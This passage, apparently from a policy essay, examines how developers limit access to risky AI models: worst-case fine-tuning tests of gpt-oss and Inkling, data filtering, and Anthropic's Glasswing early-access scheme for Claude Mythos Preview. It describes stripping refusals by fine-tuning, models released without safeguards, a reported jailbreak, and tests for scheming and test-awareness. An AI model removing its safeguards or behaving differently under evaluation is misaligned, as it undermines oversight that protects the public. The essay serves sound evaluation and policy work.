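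Once Chai-1 and Boltz-1 were public, rejected applicants could get this ability from another model. Google could still reserve AlphaFold 3 for paying customers, which has some value if they trust it more. The biosecurity case for restricting access is weaker. A delay of several months might help if a model were dangerous and defenders used the time to prepare, but DeepMind had concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release. Even with a dangerous model, an application form only controls who gets a copy. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would limit what the model can do for anyone who has it.

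DeepMind's restriction was also short-lived because DeepMind had published the method and the Protein Data Bank is free for anyone to use. A similar scheme might last longer for a model built with secret methods or private data, but the developer would have to publish even less than DeepMind did in May 2024, and other scientists would find it even harder to check its claims.

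## gpt-oss and Inkling: worst-case tests before open release

DeepMind described no experiment on how much AlphaFold 3 would help an attacker. Two developers of open-weight language models have since tried to measure this for their own models. OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines, before releasing Inkling in 2026, each trained copies of their model to stop refusing harmful requests and tested what the copies could do.

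### What refusals leave out

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by counting how many unsafe requests a model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, argues that this covers only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter first. In one of the study's tests, which asked for long written answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI had trained for biology scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

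Many attackers would not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Filters placed around a model offer no more protection, because whoever runs the model can switch them off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. The difference in dangerous abilities widened as the models got larger, so a larger model's refusals are a poorer guide to what it could do without safeguards.

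Even a very thorough tester who only sends prompts learns the worst behaviour she managed to provoke, which may not be the worst possible. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, therefore describe such results as a lower bound. For an open-weight model, the quantity a developer needs is:

worst case = max C(m(w)), over every modification m that an attacker could afford

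Here w stands for the released weights and C for the score on dangerous tasks. An ordinary refusal test examines only the unmodified weights, w. A developer that retrains the model tries some of the possible modifications, so its estimate should be closer to the worst case. The estimate is still a lower bound, since an attacker may find a modification that raises C further.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

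Wallace and colleagues tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from high ability there. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy only to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. Other copies were also trained to be as capable as possible in one of the two fields.

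The team compared these copies with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level for a model that could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Biology was the harder of the two fields to judge, because OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High there.

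| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
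| Average of four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. The troubleshooting test fits that conclusion least well, because even the unaltered gpt-oss significantly outperformed the open-weight models it was compared with. Scientists with PhDs wrote the test's questions about procedures they had used themselves but that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

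The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the others. This probably understates what the other models could do and exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, so the case for release is probably stronger than the results suggest. But it also left unclear how dangerous the existing open-weight models already were in the hands of a skilled attacker.

The team tested cybersecurity skills with hacking puzzles and five simulated computer networks. Extra training raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, but it stayed below o3's. Without hints, no model completed any of the network exercises. Repeated attempts helped, but the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, though not a well-funded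 one looking for flaws in public code.

gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, weaknesses that aren't specific to hacking. This may explain why practice at hacking helped so little. It also suggests that the reassuring result will not last, because a later model that is generally better at long tasks could be a better hacker without any special training.

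### What METR could review

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's method before the release but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights (METR, 2025). OpenAI asked only for suggestions that addressed catastrophic risk and that it could implement within 14 business days. It first showed the reviewers results from o4-mini, a different model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but it wrote that the approval process had not changed its conclusions.

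The review improved the study. OpenAI replaced a version of one biology test that had overestimated performance, and stated its assumptions about the attacker explicitly. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight.

METR's main remaining concern was what would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This is some progress since GPT-2, when OpenAI never specified what result would make it stop, but outsiders still can't tell how close gpt-oss came to the limit. METR also noted that the study did not cover a case where a biology start-up extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

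OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after the fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a second argument for release, which is that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

OpenAI can reverse most of its decisions, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss after releasing the weights. People were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, the company was able to withdraw an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

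### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small accept images and sound as well as text. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company wanted to know whether releasing the models would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their range of inputs or ease of customisation would make a dangerous ability easier to use.

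The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages. The company paired the harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, which helps to show whether a model recognises harm or merely avoids certain subjects. Both models performed in line with other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations then got early access. Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. None found an ability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Those that compared safeguards did not find Inkling's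 to be meaningfully weaker.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The altered models remained comparable to other open-weight models. Based on the whole assessment, the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

The conclusion is plausible for a model that does not lead its field, but Thinking Machines provides less evidence than OpenAI. It describes training the models to stop refusing requests, but does not describe any attempt to make them better at biology or hacking. It also gives no scores and does not name the models it used for comparison, so readers cannot check what "comparable" means.

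The company's argument about access is also incomplete. The company reasoned that Inkling would not put dangerous abilities within more people's reach, because equally strong models were already available to download. That holds if those models are as easy to run as Inkling-Small, but the company did not address this. Many people can download a model they cannot run. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a compressed version of Inkling-Small fits on one data-centre graphics processor, while Kimi K3 needs at least eight.

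### Most developers test less

OpenAI and Thinking Machines are unusual in having published such tests. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model that Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

Two months later, RAND, a US research institute, published a broader review. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers mostly use evaluation practices meant for closed models, which don't account for the risks specific to open weights. It proposes four criteria for "proportional evaluation", PE1 to PE4, which adapt testing to those risks. Of 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four criteria, and most met none.

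Safeguards that survive tampering are also rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, recorded none for the weights that Meta and xAI had published, or for the Chinese models GLM-4.6 and Qwen3. Researchers also disagree on how to measure these safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) built a common set of attacks and applied it to 21 open-weight models, because earlier studies had used such different data and settings that their results couldn't be compared.

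### How small additions accumulate

Both companies relied on marginal risk, although each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If S₀ is the best score among open-weight models today and each release adds dᵢ, then after n releases the best score is:

Sₙ = S₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Suppose open-weight models score 40% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and developers consider any gain below five points immaterial. If each release improves on the last by four points, the fourth scores 56%, above OpenAI's expert baseline of 54%. Every developer can truthfully report that its model added little, although open-weight models have gone from well below expert level to above it.

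Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High or worse without any sudden jump. They also thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar rate.

The baseline has risen quickly since then. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set.

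Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated in September 2026 that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold in a year (2^(12/3.9) ≈ 8.4). Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but after a year of such growth, a standard of "no worse than existing open-weight models" would allow the release of far more capable models.

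A developer can reply that withholding its model would not lower the total risk. Thinking Machines observed that defenders were already dealing with models at least as strong as Inkling. This is a good reason not to blame one company for a risk that would exist anyway, but it is a poor rule for the industry. Every developer just behind the leader can use the same argument, and together they make dangerous abilities cheaper and easier to obtain.

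The reply also fails when a model would be the most capable one available for download, because no comparable open model exists. A developer might point to closed models instead, as OpenAI partly did with o3. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals in biology, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the closed model or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. But a real attacker using o3 would still face OpenAI's monitoring, which does not cover downloaded models. Thinking Machines accepts that Inkling's result does not carry over to stronger models, and expects its approach to change as it nears the frontier.

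A more promising answer is that defences can improve as well. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access gradually, from a monitored API to hosted fine-tuning and eventually to the weights, while defenders repair their systems. A model that is too risky to publish today might then be acceptable later. The company admits it has not settled how to measure defenders' readiness or which findings should stop a release, so for now it can always describe the next step as justified by the evidence.

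Fixed limits would deal with accumulation more directly. Meta's framework already excludes other general-purpose AI from its baseline, and OpenAI has its High rating, but each company applies its own limit. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for shared standards with clear thresholds for open release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* favors more openness, but it would also make release depend on independent risk evaluations. It proposes exempting AI companies from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once the models passed the evaluations.

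The US government has not taken on this role. Its voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's favourable result for this defence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study with EleutherAI. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying how much text about dangerous biology they removed from the data.

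The filter worked in two steps. A program first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small language model then read the remaining documents and judged whether each contained the unwanted knowledge or just ordinary biology. This step used about 0.8% as much computation as training the model.

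For the strictest version, the team skipped the second step and discarded every document that the word search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the smaller, higher-quality set used last in training. Many of the discarded documents were harmless, but the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did poorly, but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still did poorly on the biology questions after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

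O'Brien and colleagues thus improved on those safeguards more than tenfold, but from a low starting point. Their largest attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, acknowledge that an attacker may be able to run thousands of steps in only minutes for tens of dollars. Collecting suitable text might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big.

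OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. If a fact appears in k documents and each has an even chance of removal, the chance that the model still reads it at least once is:

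P(fact remains) = 1 − (1/2)ᵏ

If half the documents in a dataset are removed at random, a fact that appears in five of them has about a 97% chance of remaining in at least one. Halving a dataset may therefore remove very little knowledge, while removing nearly every relevant document can leave a real gap. The comparison with o4-mini is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways.

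Filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text helped prevent this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Someone who already has the right scientific papers may therefore lose little by using a filtered model. A novice might lose more, because knowing a subject helps people search for the right material and may help models too. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

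It is also unclear whether filtering could work for cybersecurity. Thinking Machines thinks biology is a favourable case because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings, such as conditions and reagents, that a model has to learn from its training data. But the company warns that even in biology, a capable model might infer what the filter removed. Hacking seems to depend more on general skill at programming and long tasks. The gpt-oss study supports this, since the model's failures at hacking were mostly general rather than specific to hacking.

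Casper and colleagues' March 2026 paper still listed cybersecurity as an open question, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to defend it. They also found that filtering has worked better when researchers removed a whole field than when they removed a narrow topic. Removing all of computer security might make a model worse at hacking, but defenders would have little use for it.

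## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for selected defenders

Thinking Machines proposed widening access to a model in steps while defenders repair their systems. Anthropic had begun a version of this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier models. Filtering the training data would probably have done little to prevent this ability, because Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking and the ability came from general improvements in reasoning about code and working independently.

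*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview works. A user gives it a program and a short instruction. The model reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, tests them and returns a report with working code that exploits the flaw. In UK AISI's tests, it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending that network, so the test does not show how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

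Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explained that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. Anthropic also expected other developers to build similar models soon, and wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible before then. Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, gave selected organisations access for that purpose.

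### From withholding a flaw to withholding a model

Glasswing extends an older practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software). The vendor prepares a fix before the details become public, usually under a CVE number (an identifier from an international catalogue of flaws). The finder commonly allows 90 days and can publish anyway if the vendor does nothing, which gives the vendor a reason to act.

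Anthropic follows this convention for flaws that its own models find, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for reports made from 1 January 2027. Vendors will normally have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, and Anthropic may share details sooner if a patch comes out first. It will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers' models will soon find the same flaws, but they put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind.

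Withholding a model applies the idea of delayed disclosure to the tool that finds the flaws. In ordinary disclosure, an attacker may rediscover a flaw before the vendor patches it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares this to the risk that attackers get a substitute for a withheld model before the chosen defenders have put the model to use. The value of the delay therefore depends on how soon a substitute appears and how many defenders have access.

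The parallel with coordinated disclosure is imperfect. One vendor can repair a flaw for all its users, but no single group can use a model to repair everyone's software. Coordinated disclosure also comes with a deadline, whereas Anthropic made general release depend on better safeguards.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game in which the developer moves first, and argues for giving defenders a head start. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to exploit the flaw, so giving both the same model speeds up the attacker more. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases. These percentages depend on estimates elicited with the help of language models, so they are weak evidence of how often the strategy would work in practice. The argument about patching is more persuasive, and Glasswing's results support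 it.

### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists 12 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Many had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. IBM announced in May that it had joined.

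Partners could use the model to defend their own systems and open-source software. They reached it through Anthropic's API or cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights stayed under the control of a few companies. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million to cover participants' use of the model and promised another $4 million to open-source security groups. It set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

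On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations where a breach of their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

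Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join at any stage, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent security researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software and often earn a bounty for each valid report, could use only public models.

### Found, confirmed, reported and repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is the best-known result, but outsiders can check very little of it because most of the flaws were still secret. The count also doesn't show how many flaws the partners had repaired. Among the partners, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus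 4.6.

Anthropic published a fuller breakdown for a separate project, in which it scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed the first totals for reports and repairs. Anthropic (2026) updated those totals on its dashboard in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
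|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (from the same group) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The May candidates came from Mythos Preview, while the November figures cover all Claude models. By November, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

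Security firms confirmed 94% of the candidate bugs they reviewed from Mythos Preview, but they had reviewed only about one in six and prioritized those that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The confirmed bugs also included ones that had already been reported or that the maintainer was unlikely to fix. The model's severity ratings were less reliable, and in May reviewers agreed that a flaw was high or critical in only 62% of the cases it had rated that way.

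About 63% of the reports in the November total went straight to maintainers without the outside firms checking them, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the reports. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered some of its totals that month after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another.

Finding flaws had become much easier than dealing with them. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already sorting through a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Companies patched flaws faster, largely because they were repairing their own code. They used Anthropic's publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

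### What public records show

Mosk tested the effect of Glasswing without relying on Anthropic's counts. He used public records of 177,104 software flaws and compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model. His main equation is:

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β(Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here Nᵢₜ is the number of flaws in firm i's products that became public in month t. The term αᵢ allows for lasting differences between firms, δₜ for changes that affect all firms in a given month, and εᵢₜ for everything else. The main coefficient, β, measures the extra change at Glasswing firms once they had access, which Mosk estimated at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaw rose even more.

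When Mosk repeated the test with a false launch date one year earlier, he found no effect, which makes a long-running difference between the two groups a less likely explanation. However, Chinese firms are smaller and work under different disclosure laws. A comparison with 26 large firms from outside China gives a β of only 0.339, or about 40%, with weaker evidence. It stops in May because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June, so it misses the months when disclosures rose most.

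It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. At the average Glasswing firm, flaws credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence that the model helped. But flaws credited to the firms' own staff account for only about a third of the overall rise. Outside researchers didn't have the model, yet their reports roughly tripled. Many were newcomers, and some may have used public AI tools.

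The extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 and then 14 out of 2,200, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%. Mosk's results are therefore stronger evidence that publication did no extra harm than that Glasswing prevented attacks.

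Large vendors appeared to cope with the extra work. They fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on researchers' findings, about as quickly as before. But this measure includes only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms disclosed roughly 470 extra flaws a month, while all the partners together had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, so Mosk's data could miss a large backlog.

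### Who was left out

Small maintainers have some grounds for complaint. Anthropic scanned their code at its own expense and reported what it found, which is often more useful to a volunteer than access to an expensive model, but they lacked time to write patches. Anthropic's donations and its partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, address this need, but the repair figures suggest they fall far short.

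Foreign institutions had a stronger case at first. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry* pointed out that JPMorganChase had the model while British and European banks were reportedly still waiting. A bank benefits when Microsoft or Cisco fixes the products it buys, but nobody else will search the software the bank wrote for itself. The June expansion partly answered this objection, but Anthropic had still admitted only about 200 organisations, and it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need advanced cyber tools.

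Mosk found that independent researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They were just as likely to remain active. Some of the benefit therefore reached excluded companies, as skilled researchers moved to code the model had not searched.

Anthropic sells AI and also decided who received a valuable product early. Three launch partners (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, and Anthropic put itself on the list. The choice is still defensible on security grounds, because the Glasswing firms' products accounted for about 12% of all published CVEs, and before the launch attackers were about twice as likely to exploit flaws in them as in other software. The main weakness is the lack of accountability, since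 an excluded company could not compare itself against a published scoring system or appeal to an independent body.

The programme was harder to judge because partners initially had to keep their findings inside Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May and let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure. An Anthropic spokeswoman said partners had requested the original confidentiality terms, according to Tech Brew. That is plausible, since companies rarely want to reveal unpatched flaws, but the terms also kept useful methods from defenders outside the programme.

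Anthropic has since made some of its claims easier to check. For each open-source flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When the description comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the description. A match shows that Anthropic recorded the finding earlier, but not that the flaw is serious or that nobody else knew of it. The system also depends on descriptions being published promptly. About three weeks after the ledger of hashes opened, VulnCheck, a security company, found 10 flaws in it that were past the 90-day deadline but still undisclosed. It also found that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had already publicised. The November dashboard includes that flaw.

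The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, thought the whole episode was marketing. He wrote that Anthropic added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay, two months after calling it too dangerous to release. He meant Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic put on general sale on 9 June. Anthropic had always said it would release such a model once it had better safeguards, and the less restricted Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted partners. But a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed good enough safeguards, and outsiders had little chance to judge what had changed in that week.

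### When the defender is not on the list

Safeguards often can't distinguish defenders from attackers, because both may ask how an exploit works. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while responding to an attack by AI agents, which outside examiners later investigated. Closed models refused its legitimate requests, so it used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that had refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

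GLM-5.2 was far from the best model for such work. Mosk cites a US government evaluation in which it scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2. But Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without asking a developer for approval in the middle of an attack. The model's lack of refusals also makes it useful to criminals. The case therefore supports open weights for emergency defence, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more from them overall than criminals do.

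Vetting also has to happen before an emergency to work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards. That would help a company that had enrolled before an attack, but the company would still have to send Anthropic the details.

OpenAI also offers vetted access to its cyber tools through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The scheme already covered GPT-5.5 when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous abilities in September 2026. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

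Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, while OpenAI tried to withhold one ability and release the rest of its model. OpenAI's approach lets far more people use and study the model for other purposes, but it relies on safeguards that attackers can probe every day. Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement when it sold Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. In both cases, the developer still decides who counts as a defender.

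### The US government's role

The White House published the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order asks developers to let the US government examine "covered models" before any other trusted partner. Participation is voluntary. The threshold for coverage is classified, so the public cannot tell whether the government applies it consistently.

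Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not easily comply otherwise. The government cited national security and a disagreement with Anthropic over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards.

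If the jailbreak was serious, stopping access was a reasonable response, and Anthropic could do it only because it still held the weights. But the restriction was based on nationality rather than on what people were doing with the model. It would have cut off a British hospital repairing its systems but not an American criminal. The wider suspension then cut off American defenders too.

Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. RUSI argues that the episode will encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, since they have seen that Washington can end their access overnight. That would weaken control over time, because defenders preparing for a cutoff have good reason to choose open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

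RUSI does not object to governments inspecting models. It contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate general-purpose models. With published rules, companies and foreign partners would know in advance what could make them lose access. RUSI also wants shared standards across the industry, because a company negotiating alone has little power to resist political pressure.

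### How long should the head start last?

Even if everyone agreed on the first recipients, someone would have to decide when to give others access. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this decision with a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A policymaker can give the bank exclusive use of the AI model for a period and can make it liable for some or all of the harm from a breach.

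The two policies work together because an exclusive window gives the bank time to repair its flaws and liability gives it a reason to use that time. So liability should be at least as strong under a longer window as under a shorter one. Full liability is not always best, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws will hurry to find one first. The bank may then spend more on extra defence than society saves in expected harm. Gans derives these results for a bank that starts with little exposure to attack.

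A simplified example shows the main trade-off. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from Gans. Suppose that releasing a model to everyone today would cause $100 million in expected harm. During an exclusive window, the bank removes 20% of the remaining risk each week. Each week of delay costs everyone else $5 million in lost benefits. After a window of T weeks, the total cost in millions of dollars is:

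total cost = 100 × 0.8ᵀ + 5T

| Exclusive window | Expected harm after release | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 4 weeks | $41 million | $20 million | $61 million |
| 7 weeks | $21 million | $35 million | $56 million |
| 10 weeks | $11 million | $50 million | $61 million |

Staged access with a seven-week window is best here. If delay cost more than $20 million a week, immediate release would be best, because even the first week of delay would cost more than it saved. If broad access were worth less than $56 million in total, never releasing the model would be cheaper than either staged or immediate release. Gans's model also produces all three outcomes, and he finds that when availability is more valuable, this can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability.

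If a bank facing weaker liability searches less and removes only 10% of the remaining risk each week, the seven-week window costs about $83 million instead of $56 million. Stronger liability is worth having if the extra searching costs less than the $27 million difference. This calculation leaves out the attacker who hurries, who would make strong liability less attractive.

Gans also finds that better search tools for both sides make staged access the better choice in more situations but don't necessarily lengthen the best window. Suppose a stronger model raises the initial harm to $150 million but lets the bank remove 40% of the remaining risk each week. Immediate release is now much worse, but the best window shrinks to five weeks because the bank removes risk faster.

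Glasswing differs from this example in two ways that reduce the value of waiting. First, attackers may not need Anthropic's model. UK AISI judged that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind US models on cyber tasks, and Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If attackers in the example got an equally good model after four weeks, withholding this one from them any longer would give no further protection.

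Many defenders also lack access. If organisations outside the programme bear half of the initial $100 million risk and cannot reduce it, a seven-week window costs about $95 million in total, only slightly less than immediate release. The best window shortens to four weeks and saves only about $10 million.

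## GLM-5.3: open weights after a two-week delay

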